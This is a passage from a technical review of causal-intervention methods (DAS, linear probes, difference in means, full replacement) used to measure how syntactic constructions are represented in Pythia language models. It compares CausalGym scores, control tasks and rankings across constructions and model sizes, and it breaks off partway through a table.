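Tanyel and Ayvaz divide each effect by the total effect to distinguish constructions that are hard to change from those where there is little to change. An effect of 1 out of a total of 1.2 then counts as a near-complete success, and an effect of 2 out of a total of 8 counts as a weak one. Raw log odds ratios would rank the second higher. The division becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero, so Tanyel and Ayvaz keep only the tasks and models for which the total effect is clearly positive.

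The total effect is an exact limit for full replacement only when the replacement covers the last word after the last layer, or all positions of one layer (if the two sentences have the same length and line up). Replacing the vectors at only some positions mixes the two sentences and can exceed the total effect. On a sentiment task in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the vectors at the adjective and the verb and obtained 120% of the total effect in layer 14 and 122% in layer 15. Of the seven models, only this one exceeded 100% in that experiment. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compare a trained direction with full replacement at the same site rather than with the total effect.

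### A different measure for negative polarity items

Kumon and Yanaka changed the formula because of the NPI constructions, where they consider "some" largely irrelevant to whether a context licenses "any". In CausalGym's version, the score for "No/The consultant" depends equally on the probabilities of "any" and "some". If an intervention halves the probability of "some" and leaves that of the NPI "any" unchanged, the log odds ratio still rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

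They compare the same word in the two sentences instead. Suppose "any" has a probability of 0.04 after the opening with "No" and 0.01 after the one with "The". The experimenter then intervenes in both directions. With values from the "No" sentence, "any" rises to 0.03 in the "The" sentence. With values from the "The" sentence, it falls to 0.015 in the "No" sentence. The score is

ln(0.04/0.01 × 0.03/0.015) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

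Completely swapping the two probabilities would give ln 16 ≈ 2.77. Damage that lowers the probability of "any" by the same proportion in both directions cancels out.

For filler-gap dependencies, the two formulas give the same average because the scores for a pair's two orders contain the same eight probabilities and add up to the same total under either formula. For NPIs, Kumon and Yanaka keep only the order in which the NPI is the base sentence's word. This leaves "some" out of the calculation, so their NPI scores are not comparable with CausalGym's. Comparing filler-gap and NPI scores within their study also requires some caution, because a filler-gap score reflects changes in the probabilities of both next words, while an NPI score reflects a change in only one.

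### Average scores by method

The largest model in CausalGym is Pythia-6.9B, with 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives each method's overall score, averaged over all 29 tasks. The last column converts the logarithm back into the factor by which a typical intervention multiplied the odds.

| Method | Log odds ratio | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 21,000 |
| Full replacement | 4.20 | 67 |
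| Linear probe | 3.42 | 31 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 18 |
| 2-means clustering | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Using a single direction out of several thousand, the probe achieves about four fifths of the effect of full replacement. This is good evidence that much of this grammatical information lies along one line. Random directions score near zero, so an arbitrary small disturbance does not produce the effect.

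The DAS score is harder to interpret because it is more than twice the score for full replacement, which transfers the whole activation, including the part that DAS transfers.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Training can push DAS beyond the effect of the source sentence, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the source sentence's word approaches 1. In the example above, the model gives "are" a probability of only 0.5 on the source sentence, but raising it further would still lower the loss. A direction that brought "are" to 0.95 and "is" to 0.001 would score ln 5,700 ≈ 8.65, more than double the ceiling of 4.09.

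Tanyel and Ayvaz work out when such a direction exists. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase the log odds fastest. For small changes, full replacement has an effect of w·Δ. One-dimensional replacement along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

(w·d)(d·Δ)

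The effect of swapping an activation along one direction depends on how strongly the prediction responds to a move in that direction and how far the swap moves the activation. If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one add up to the effect of replacing the whole activation. So swapping one direction can have a larger effect than full replacement only if swapping the others has a negative combined effect.

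They illustrate this in two dimensions with Δ = (1, 0), so the two sentences differ only in the first coordinate, and w = (1, 1), so the prediction depends on both.

- Full replacement gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.
- A swap along (1, 0), the direction in which the sentences really differ, also gives 1.
- A swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), gives 1.31 × 0.92 ≈ 1.21.
- The remaining direction, about (−0.38, 0.92), gives −0.21, which brings the sum back to 1.

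The halfway direction performs best because it moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two sentences do not differ. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it undoes this movement. DAS has not separated the grammatical feature from another difference that worked against it, because the example contains no such difference.

How much a trained direction can gain depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the best direction exceeds full replacement by a factor of

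½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.21 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. The effect can be inflated more when the difference between the sentences points further away from the direction the prediction responds to. Under similar idealised conditions, difference in means gives exactly the effect of full replacement. It has no training objective that would reward a larger effect, which is consistent with its position in the table.

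The formulas ignore the curvature of a real network, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the idea experimentally, on 90 tasks and fourteen models from six families. The tasks include all 29 from CausalGym and the constructions from Kumon and Yanaka. At the last word after the last layer, full replacement gives the exact total effect, and ordinary DAS produced a larger effect on almost all tasks. DAS also produced a larger effect than full replacement at most sites inside the network, including some where full replacement had no significant effect. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of full replacement instead of making the desired word as probable as possible.

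This is strong evidence that DAS scores are high in large part because of how the direction was trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's advantage over full replacement on CausalGym to inflated effects. DAS's lead also doesn't come from finding better positions in the sentence. When used to compare how hard constructions are to change, a DAS score mixes how strongly the model distinguishes the sentences with how far training can push the prediction beyond that distinction.

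### Arbitrary words as a control

Arora and colleagues had already tried to discount this freedom by adapting an idea from research on probes. If a classifier can learn arbitrary labels as easily as real ones, its accuracy is little evidence about the activations it reads. The control version of each task keeps the openings but replaces the correct next words with two arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give". For gender agreement, "John walked because" is paired with "dog" and "Jane walked because" with "give", which are pairings a language model has no basis for making.

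Selectivity is the log odds ratio on the real words minus the log odds ratio on the arbitrary ones. The researchers compute it for each layer and region, take the highest value in each layer, and average over the layers as before. An intervention with a log odds ratio of 5 on the real words and 4 on the arbitrary ones has a selectivity of 1.

The subtraction reverses the ranking of the methods. In Pythia-6.9B, average selectivity is 3.79 for the probe, 2.85 for difference in means and 2.48 for DAS. Full replacement reaches 4.36. DAS keeps a narrow lead over the probe only in the smallest Pythia models. The subtraction changes the results for individual constructions just as much. The two "ever/never" tasks have DAS scores above 14 before the subtraction and about 1 after it.

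These averages imply that, at the positions where DAS changed the real words most, it shifted the control words "dog" and "give" by at least about 7.5 on average (9.95 − 2.48). That is well above the 4.20 that full replacement achieved on the correct words. The openings differ visibly, for example "No" versus "The", and DAS can find a direction that turns this difference into a preference for almost any word.

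Selectivity has its own weakness, which is that a negative control effect raises it. The control effect is negative when the intervention moves the model towards the wrong arbitrary word. For example, an effect of 3 on the real words and −1 on the arbitrary ones gives a selectivity of 4. The control effect must have been negative at some positions for both the probe and full replacement, because their selectivity is higher than their raw score (3.79 against 3.42, and 4.36 against 4.20).

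"Dog" and "give" are not always neutral, because "give" is a verb and a verb is more likely after some openings than others. For example, "give" can follow "What the young man did was" but can hardly follow "What the young man ate was". This is probably why the result for full replacement on that cleft task rises from 5.81 before the subtraction to 12.71 after it.

The sign of such an effect depends on which arbitrary word the researchers assigned to which sentence. The probe, difference in means and full replacement make the same change to the activation whatever the next words are, because the control keeps the same two classes. Swapping "dog" and "give" would therefore turn a control effect of −1 into +1 and reduce the selectivity in the example from 4 to 2. DAS, however, trains a new direction for the control and can adapt to either assignment. A fairer control would average over both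 assignments, or over many pairs of words. The large drop for DAS is convincing even without such averaging, but small differences in selectivity between constructions may reflect only how well "give" happens to fit as the next word.

A low DAS selectivity also does not prove that a model lacks the construction. If DAS can greatly change the relative probabilities of any pair of words, its effect on the real words will be only slightly larger, even in a model that handles the construction perfectly.

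### Trained directions and features the model uses

The doubt is strongest for models that have learned nothing. Arora and colleagues ran DAS on Pythia-1B checkpoints from successive stages of training, and it had an effect even before training began. They note that this agrees with earlier work, in which a variant of DAS had substantial effects on randomly initialised models and with irrelevant next words.

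An intervention can have an effect even in a model with random weights, because the vector for "No" still differs from the vector for "The", and the residual stream carries that difference to the output.

In the same experiments, DAS still largely agreed with the probe on which regions of the sentence had the greatest effect in each layer, although it found larger effects throughout. So its pattern of high and low scores may be more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

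Makelov and Wu, in the dispute mentioned earlier, disagree about whether such an effect can mislead even in a fully trained model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses "disconnected" for the direction that has no influence on the output and "dormant" for the one that is normally inactive. Of the two, only the disconnected direction differs between the two sentences. Swapping along either direction alone does nothing, but in a swap along their sum, the difference in the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

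Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a book to Mary. The model should predict the final name, "Mary". Earlier research had found that it does so partly by tracking whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two mentioned, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They tried to change this position signal and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. On their scale, 0% means no change, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

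Replacing all the intermediate values of the layer-8 MLP block had an effect of −8%, a slight change in the wrong direction. Replacing only the values along a single direction that DAS trained in the same place had an effect of 46.7%. The block has 3,072 intermediate values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the intermediate dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the DAS direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect dropped to 13.5%. It should not have dropped if it came from the part of the direction that can affect the output.

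In the residual stream, by contrast, full replacement gave 123.6% and the DAS direction gave 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation and argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Interchange accuracy would barely have revealed the problem in the MLP block, since the suspicious direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases.

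Wu and colleagues object that a dormant direction need not make an intervention unfaithful. An example from Makelov and colleagues' own paper helps to explain why this objection is hard to dismiss. A tiny network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value appears disconnected, the second appears dormant, and the third seems to carry the signal.

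If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third value changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two values, which looks like the illusion, changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

But this description depends on the choice of axes, and nothing in the network's behaviour favours those axes over the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). With these directions, (1, 1, 0), the supposedly illusory one, carries the whole signal. The direction (1, −1, 2) is disconnected, because changes along it have no effect on the output, and (−1, 1, 1) is dormant, because the value along it is always zero. The third hidden value, which looked genuine before, lies along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions.

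Makelov and colleagues accept this about the toy network but do not think it applies to the MLP direction in GPT-2. There, the change of axes would have to mix values from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream, which the architecture keeps apart. They also consider whether the MLP block really does hold two representations of the feature that normally cancel out. Their results suggest that, if so, almost every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair, which they find implausible. The disagreement is partly about whether a network's division into components should count in deciding which directions are real.

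CausalGym intervenes only on the residual stream, so the MLP example does not apply to it directly. The comparison with full replacement does apply, and it can be made without taking a position on dormant directions. DAS produced a larger effect than full replacement both in the MLP block (46.7% against −8%) and in the residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), where Makelov and colleagues accept the direction as genuine. A direction that the model does use can therefore also produce an inflated score.

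## Which constructions come out hardest

Which of the 29 CausalGym tasks is hardest to change in Pythia-6.9B depends on the intervention method and how its effect is scored. With full replacement and with probe directions, the hardest is a filler-gap dependency that spans four levels of embedding. With DAS, it is a garden path in which the verb is the cue. When the effect on arbitrary words is subtracted, the lowest DAS score is instead for a filler-gap dependency inside a longer subject, although the model gets that construction right nine times out of ten.

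Arora and colleagues published these measurements in 2024 using Pythia models from 2023, which are much weaker than current models. No newer set of scores appears to cover as many constructions with as many methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a larger collection of tasks in 2026, but to compare interventions, not constructions. According to the systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), 62% of interpretability articles on syntax deal with only one syntactic category, and another 24% with two.

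The more recent intervention studies cover few constructions. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) examines only syntactic islands, which are phrases that a filler cannot leave. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models but tests only three constructions. Their scores also cannot be added to CausalGym's ranking because they are calculated differently. *Causal Drawbridges* subtracts the score of a control direction trained with flipped labels, and Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues summarise each position by its best layer, whereas CausalGym averages over layers.

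### Scores for thirteen tasks

The table covers 13 of the 29 tasks, with at least one from each group. Accuracy is the share of test sentences for which the unaltered model gives the correct next word a higher probability than its alternative, so guessing gives 0.50. The other columns are overall log odds ratios, and a low value means the construction was hard to change. For the probe, the table shows each task's result at the better of the two penalty strengths.

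| Task | Differing words | Accuracy | DAS | Better probe | Difference in means | Full replacement | DAS selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender agreement | John / Jane | 0.99 | 4.18 | 3.58 | 1.37 | 3.81 | 3.15 |
| Subject-verb agreement across a subject relative clause | guard / guards | 0.99 | 5.23 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 4.68 | 3.84 |
| NPI "any/some" | No / The | 0.99 | 11.13 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 1.55 |
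| NPI "ever/never" | No / The | 0.99 | 15.05 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.91 | 1.04 |
| Garden path, "who was", with modifier | who was / – | 0.57 | 16.65 | 1.37 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 2.58 |
| Garden path, comma, with modifier | , / – | 0.85 | 17.55 | 1.61 | 0.95 | 2.55 | 5.03 |
| Garden path, verb, with modifier | slept / shot | 0.71 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.86 | 1.08 |
| Subordination, short version | While the / The | 0.87 | 18.25 | 2.52 | 3.50 | 5.42 | 5.45 |
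| Pseudo-cleft, short version | did / ate | 1.00 | 14.71 | 4.53 | 1.43 | 5.81 | 2.17 |
| Object gap | that / what | 0.77 | 11.15 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.39 | 1.27 |
| Gap in a prepositional phrase | that / who | 0.95 | 12.97 | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.69 | 2.82 |
| Gap inside a longer subject | that / who | 0.90 | 9.95 | 4.35 | 4.33 | 4.84 | 0.43 |
| Gap under four levels of embedding | that / what | 0.52 | 4.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

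Some filler-gap dependencies are among the easiest constructions in the table to change, and others are among the hardest. Intervening along the probe direction multiplies the odds by about 700 when the gap is in a prepositional phrase, but by only 1.4 when there are four levels of embedding. Only the "ever/never" task with the kind of relative clause shown in the table scores higher than the prepositional-phrase gap. The object gap is the shortest dependency, but its score falls between these two, so scores do not simply decline with the distance between filler and gap.

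### Four rankings that disagree

The methods disagree about much more than which task ranks last. By the better probe's scores, the twelve hardest tasks are the two deeply embedded filler-gap tasks, all six garden-path tasks and all four subordination tasks. Every task on agreement, reflexives and NPIs is easier.

Ranking the tasks by raw DAS score gives a very different set of hardest tasks. The eleven hardest are the four on agreement, the three on reflexive pronouns, the two garden paths with a changed verb, and the two deeply embedded filler-gap tasks. All eleven score below 6, and the next task scores 8.93. DAS does best on the short subordination task and the four garden paths whose cue is "who was" or a comma, and all five are among the twelve hardest for the probe.

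A task's difficulty rank can change a lot with the method. Agreement across an object relative clause ("The guard that the customers hated") is the third easiest of the 29 tasks by probe score (6.16) but the tenth hardest by DAS score (5.82).

Ranking the tasks by DAS selectivity changes the order again. All four NPI tasks and four of the six filler-gap tasks are now among the ten lowest. The "ever/never" task in the table has the fifth-lowest selectivity, even though it is the easiest task for both the probe and full replacement.

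The gap inside a longer subject has the lowest selectivity, 0.43, but this does not mean that the construction resists change. At the positions where DAS changed the real next words most, it changed them by 9.95, so it must have shifted "dog" and "give" by at least 9.5 (9.95 − 0.43). Full replacement, which involves no training, reaches 4.84 on this task, above its average of 4.20.

Small differences within a ranking mean little. Two CausalGym tasks test a gap in a prepositional phrase, and their published examples differ only in "who" and "what", yet full replacement scores 6.69 on one and 5.19 on the other. That difference of 1.5, a factor of about 4.5 in the odds, is larger than the differences between many neighbouring tasks.

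The score also depends on which next words are compared. The two NPI tasks in the table have the same "No/The" contrast and the same kind of relative clause, but full replacement scores 6.91 with "ever/never" and 4.14 with "any/some", a 16-fold difference in the odds. This is probably because "never" is very odd after "No consultant has", while "some" remains possible after "No consultant has shown", so the model can separate "ever" from "never" more sharply.

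Gender agreement is similarly loose. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out that "James lied because she told him to" is grammatical if an earlier sentence introduced Mary. "He" is only the expected continuation, which may help explain why full replacement scores no more than 3.81 on a task with an accuracy of 0.99.

### The probe's share of full replacement

Dividing a method's score by the score for full replacement gives a rough idea of how much of an activation's information lies along the chosen direction. Arora and colleagues give the scores but do not calculate these ratios.

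| Task | Probe ÷ full replacement | Difference in means ÷ full replacement | DAS ÷ full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under four levels of embedding | 1.03 | 1.03 | 13.88 |
| Gap in a prepositional phrase | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| NPI "ever/never" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.18 |
| Subject-verb agreement across a subject relative clause | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| Gender agreement | 0.94 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
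| Pseudo-cleft, short version | 0.78 | 0.25 | 2.53 |
| Garden path, comma, with modifier | 0.63 | 0.37 | 6.88 |
| Garden path, verb, with modifier | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Subordination, short version | 0.46 | 0.65 | 3.37 |
| Garden path, "who was", with modifier | 0.34 | 0.55 | 4.16 |

The division changes the ranking because it accounts for how strongly the model distinguishes the two sentences, as Tanyel and Ayvaz's division by the total effect does. The short subordination task has a middling probe score of 2.52, but full replacement reaches 5.42, so the probe direction transfers less than half of the available effect. The garden path with a changed verb has a lower probe score than the one with "who was" (0.98 against 1.37) but a higher ratio, because the available effect is smaller.

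A different kind of intervention shows the same reversal for agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) picked out 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B and replaced their activations with those from the source sentence. They report the effect as a share of the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences. The share was 78% when nothing came between subject and verb, the lowest of their four sentence types, and 83% when a prepositional phrase did.

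The simplest sentences, which are the hardest to change when the effect is measured as a share, are the easiest in raw log odds. Without an intervening phrase, the model's preference runs from +6.49 for the base sentence to −6.49 for the source sentence, a distance of 12.98, and the intervention covers 78% of it, or 10.1. With a prepositional phrase, the distance is only 6.96, and the intervention covers 83% of it, or 5.8. The researchers selected the neurons and the head using sentences with a prepositional phrase, which may also have lowered the share for the other sentences.

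The ratio is almost meaningless when the scores are near chance. For the gap under four levels of embedding, it is 0.33 divided by 0.32, or 1.03. If the score for full replacement had been 0.1 higher, the ratio would have fallen to 0.79, whereas the same change for the gap in a prepositional phrase would have lowered the ratio only from 0.98 to 0.97. Nor is a ratio of 1.03 evidence that the probe works well, since transferring all of a negligible difference leaves the prediction essentially unchanged.

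Even for constructions the model knows well, the ratio is not the exact share that one direction carries at one place in the network. Each overall score uses the best region of the sentence in each layer, and that region may differ between a probe and full replacement.

### Does the model know the construction?

The most convincing explanation for the deepest embedding is that the model doesn't know the construction. Its accuracy of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing, and even replacing the whole activation multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so there is almost nothing to transfer. DAS still multiplies the odds by about 85, but the freedom it has in training explains this better than a hidden representation of the dependency does.

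The filler-gap tasks as a group support the same explanation. Arranged by accuracy, their full-replacement scores rise without exception:

- four levels of embedding: accuracy 0.52, score 0.32
- three levels of embedding: 0.59, score 1.33
- object gap: 0.77, score 3.39
- gap inside a longer subject: 0.90, score 4.84
- gap in a prepositional phrase, with "what": 0.92, score 5.19
- gap in a prepositional phrase, with "who": 0.95, score 6.69

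The comparison covers only six tasks, and both columns depend on the same probabilities, so it is partly a consistency check. Within this family, though, the constructions hardest to change are the ones the model handles worst.

Other tasks have longer versions that allow a closer comparison, because they add a modifier but keep the cue and the next words. In the garden path with a changed verb, inserting "who told bad jokes" lowers accuracy from 0.81 to 0.71 and the full-replacement score from 3.27 to 1.86. In the garden path with a comma, accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.85 and the score from 3.99 to 2.55. Both also fall in the "who was" garden path and the pseudo-cleft. The extra words apparently weaken the model's response to the cue even without intervention. DAS scores do not reliably follow this pattern. In the garden path with a comma, adding the modifier raises the DAS score from 16.11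 to 17.55.

Across families of constructions, the model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how strongly an intervention affects its output. Accuracy on the longer "who was" garden path is only 0.57, but full replacement scores 4.00, which is close to the average for all tasks and multiplies the odds by about 55. The model probably prefers the same next word after both openings but by very different margins, so it gets only about half the sentences right even though it responds strongly to the cue. Low accuracy on this task therefore does not mean that there is no feature to change.

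Gender agreement is the reverse case, because the model almost always gets it right, but 12 of the 20 tasks on which it is less accurate have a higher full-replacement score.

Training checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages, allow a more direct test because the construction stays the same and only the model's knowledge changes. Kumon and Yanaka applied full replacement to the residual stream of Pythia-1B at several points in its 143,000 training steps, comparing embedded questions ("The man knows who the teacher liked") with pseudo-clefts. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) found that embedded questions were about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in a collection of English texts.

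The scores for both constructions rose throughout training. Embedded questions came close to their final level by step 4,000, but pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Testing the model only at that point would have underestimated how far pseudo-clefts could eventually change. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that models learn frequent constructions earlier, and they found the same trend in their other filler-gap constructions. They did not vary frequency independently of other factors, however, so some other difference between the constructions could contribute.

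A construction that takes longer to learn is not always harder to change once the model is trained. Arora and colleagues found that Pythia-1B learned the dependency with a gap in a prepositional phrase later than the licensing of "any". Yet in the fully trained model, full replacement has a larger effect on the dependency, scoring 6.22 compared with 4.41 for "any" across a subject relative clause.

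### Is one direction enough?

A construction could also be hard to change because the model stores it along several directions, or in a non-linear form, while the experimenter swaps only one direction. A large effect from replacing the whole representation, but a small one from swapping any single direction, would suggest this.

Agreement, negative polarity items and most filler-gap tasks do not show this sign. The probe reaches 94% of the full-replacement score for agreement across a subject relative clause, 98% for the gap in a prepositional phrase, and 111% for agreement across an object relative clause.

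Yao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for agreement, because they also tested what remains when the direction is left out. In Pythia-1B, one attention head in a late layer brings most of the information about the subject's number to the last word before the verb. Using phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", they trained a DAS direction within this head's 256-dimensional output and compared three replacements.

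| What they replaced | Preference for the base verb afterwards | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.48 | 0% |
| The head's whole output | −1.25 | 68% |
| The single direction | −1.50 | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | +3.71 | −3.3% |

A complete change would have taken the preference to −3.48, a distance of 6.96. Replacing the whole output moved it by 4.73, or 68% of that distance. Replacing only the single direction moved it slightly further, as DAS directions often do. When the researchers replaced everything except that direction (last row), the preference moved only slightly, and the wrong way. Setting the direction to its average value, instead of the source sentence's value, removed 71% of the preference, while doing the same to the other 255 dimensions removed none of it.

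So one direction is enough for number at this head, but the same direction may not work throughout the model. In a preliminary analysis of the residual stream, Yao and colleagues could also confine number to one dimension, but that dimension seemed to change from layer to layer as MLP blocks added more information about number. CausalGym allows for this by fitting a separate direction at every layer.

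The garden path and subordination tasks are the best candidates for needing more than one direction. The probe's direction transfers between 34% and 78% of the full-replacement score on these ten tasks, and between 67% and 111% on the other nineteen. But a low percentage may only mean that the probe found a poor direction. Difference in means finds a better single direction in both the longer "who was" garden path, where it transfers 55% to the probe's 34%, and the short subordination task, where it transfers 65% to the probe's 46%.

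CausalGym's scores, including those for DAS, don't show whether the missing part of the effect lies along further directions or whether the simpler methods missed the best single direction. DAS scores 16.65 on the longer "who was" garden path, four times as much as full replacement. One direction is therefore enough to move the prediction, but this doesn't show that the direction carries the grammatical feature. A fairer test would use Tanyel and Ayvaz's objective of matching full replacement, first with one direction and then with two or more, and check whether the match improves.

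### Do the differing words decide the ranking?

The tasks differ in vocabulary as well as grammar. In some, the same two function words distinguish every sentence pair, such as "that" and "who" or "No" and "The", while in others the distinguishing words are nouns, verbs or names that vary from pair to pair. This difference explains much of the disagreement between methods.

With "No" and "The" at the start of the sentence, part of the agreement between methods is a mathematical necessity. Pythia reads from left to right, so the vector at the first word depends on that word alone. Call it n for "No" and t for "The". These two vectors are the same in every test sentence, whatever comes afterwards. Difference in means gives the direction t − n. If the experimenter replaces the value along this direction, the activation moves from n by the whole of t − n and arrives at

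n + (t − n) = t

Full replacement would have produced exactly the same result. This holds at that word in every layer, and would hold even in a network with random weights. The high ratios for the NPI tasks are therefore weaker evidence for a neat grammatical direction than the similar ratio for subject-verb agreement.

The filler "who" follows phrases such as "I know" or "My friend reported", so its vector varies a little, but the difference between "that" and "who" should still be similar from pair to pair. The probe and difference in means score 6.57 and 6.47 on the gap in a prepositional phrase, 4.35 and 4.33 on the gap inside a longer subject, and 3.41 each on the object gap.

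With nouns or names, the difference between the two activations varies from pair to pair. It equals m + e, where m is the average difference and e is the part specific to that pair. Replacement along m transfers the shared part but not most of e. This would be ideal if m contained only the grammatical feature, but in a limited sample m also contains accidental differences between the words on each side. The probe is trained to separate the classes, so it can exclude some of these differences.

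The scores fit this account. Difference in means reaches 81% of the probe's score for agreement across a subject relative clause, where the nouns vary. It reaches only 38% for gender agreement, where "John" and "Jane" differ in many ways besides gender, and 32% for the short pseudo-cleft, which contrasts "did" with verbs such as "ate".

Principal component analysis does even worse when the words vary, as it did in the smallest Pythia model. It scores 0.32 on agreement across a subject relative clause and 0.06 on the short pseudo-cleft, while difference in means scores 3.56 and 1.43. On the "ever/never" task, where the words are fixed, principal component analysis almost matches difference in means (6.55 against 6.75). But on the "any/some" task in the table, where the words are also fixed, it scores only 1.79 against 3.85, perhaps because at later words in the sentence other differences have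 become larger than the trace of "No" or "The".

A clearer exception is the group of tasks in which one sentence has words or punctuation that the other lacks: "While the" instead of "The", an added "who was", or an added comma. In these tasks, principal component analysis and difference in means give almost identical scores (3.49 and 3.50 in the short subordination task), so the grammatical contrast seems to dominate the activations. The probe does worse than difference in means on subordination and "who was", but better where the cue is a comma.

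One possible reason is that adding words shifts the position of everything after them, so the activations differ in position as well as in grammar. Another is that the probe trains poorly on these activations. On the short subordination task, the probe scored higher than difference in means in the 70-million-parameter model (3.67 against 2.84) but lower in Pythia-6.9B. Arora and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

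Word variety may also explain the odd ranking that DAS produces. In the seven tasks on agreement and reflexives, DAS scores between 0.90 and 1.12 times as high as full replacement. In the two garden paths with a changed verb, it scores 1.39 and 1.64 times as high, and in the remaining twenty tasks, between 1.94 and 13.88 times as high. In the nine tasks with the lowest ratios, both sentences use varying nouns, names or verbs. In the other twenty, at least one side of the contrast is a function word, a comma or nothing.

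This division matches Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, in which a trained direction gains more over full replacement as the angle widens between the two sentences' difference and the direction that affects the prediction. The difference between "No" and "The" includes everything that distinguishes the two words, most of which probably doesn't affect "any" or "ever". Averaging over many nouns cancels much of the irrelevant difference and leaves something closer to grammatical number. If the formula applied exactly, the ratio of 1.12 for agreement would correspond to an angle of about 36 degrees and the ratio of 2.18 for "ever/never" to about 73 degrees. These angles are only illustrative, since the formula assumes small changes and the scores are averages over layers.

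On this reading, agreement is among the hardest constructions for DAS because its varied nouns leave the training less room to inflate the score. The scores alone don't prove this, because the tasks also differ in their next words, and some pairs of words may be easier to shift than others. The control with "dog" and "give" uses the same words in every task, which makes that difference less likely to be the whole explanation. At the positions where DAS had its largest effect on the real words, it shifted the control words by at least 14.0 in the "ever/never" task and at least 1.4 for agreement across a subject relative clause, although the true value for agreement could be higher.

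The order is similar in newer models. Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS directions in the multilingual models mGPT and Tiny Aya, and in the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Within a single language, the effects were larger for object gaps than for number and gender agreement. CausalGym's raw DAS scores have the same order, with 11.15 for the object gap, 4.93 for number agreement across a prepositional phrase and 4.18 for gender agreement.

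Lack of knowledge probably does not explain the lower agreement scores in these models. The models reached at least 90% accuracy on 115 of the 128 combinations of model and sentence template, and Boguraev and colleagues trained the directions only on examples that the model got right. But the English sentences again contrast a fixed "that" and "what" with varied nouns and names, so the study cannot separate the effect of the construction from the effect of the words.

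Kumon and Yanaka did vary the fillers and the next words, and their DAS directions in the attention output had less effect than full replacement. One would expect this if fixed words had inflated the earlier filler-gap scores. However, CausalGym's directions come from the residual stream, where DAS and full replacement may compare differently.

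## How the ranking changes with model size

Arora and colleagues published CausalGym scores for nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the hardest of the 29 tasks to change with full replacement is the pseudo-cleft with a modifier, which adds a clause about buying the ingredients before "was" in "What the young man did/ate was". In the largest model, it is the seventh easiest. Pythia models share their training data, so differences in training text cannot explain the changes in ranking.

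The ranking of constructions in the 14M model does not predict the ranking in the 6.9B model. The rank correlation between their full-replacement scores is 0.00, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the 6.9B ranking is 0.59 for the 160M model and 0.86 for the 410M model, so most of the reordering happens among the small models.

A few constructions account for much of the change in ranking. Four of the five hardest tasks in the 14M model are among the seven easiest in the 6.9B model: the longer pseudo-cleft, both "ever/never" tasks, and the gap in a prepositional phrase introduced by "who". The fifth, the longer garden path with a changed verb ("slept/shot"), is the third hardest in the 6.9B model.

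### Early, late and barely at all

The table follows four tasks through all nine models. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, then the log odds ratio for full replacement.

| Model | Pseudo-cleft with modifier | Gap in a prepositional phrase ("who") | Number agreement across a prepositional phrase | Gap under four levels of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 3.28 | 0.52 / 0.27 |
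| 31M | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.67 / 1.03 | 0.77 / 3.31 | 0.52 / 0.27 |
| 70M | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 1.94 | 1.00 / 4.96 | 0.51 / 0.37 |
| 160M | 0.54 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 3.20 | 0.98 / 4.49 | 0.50 / 0.02 |
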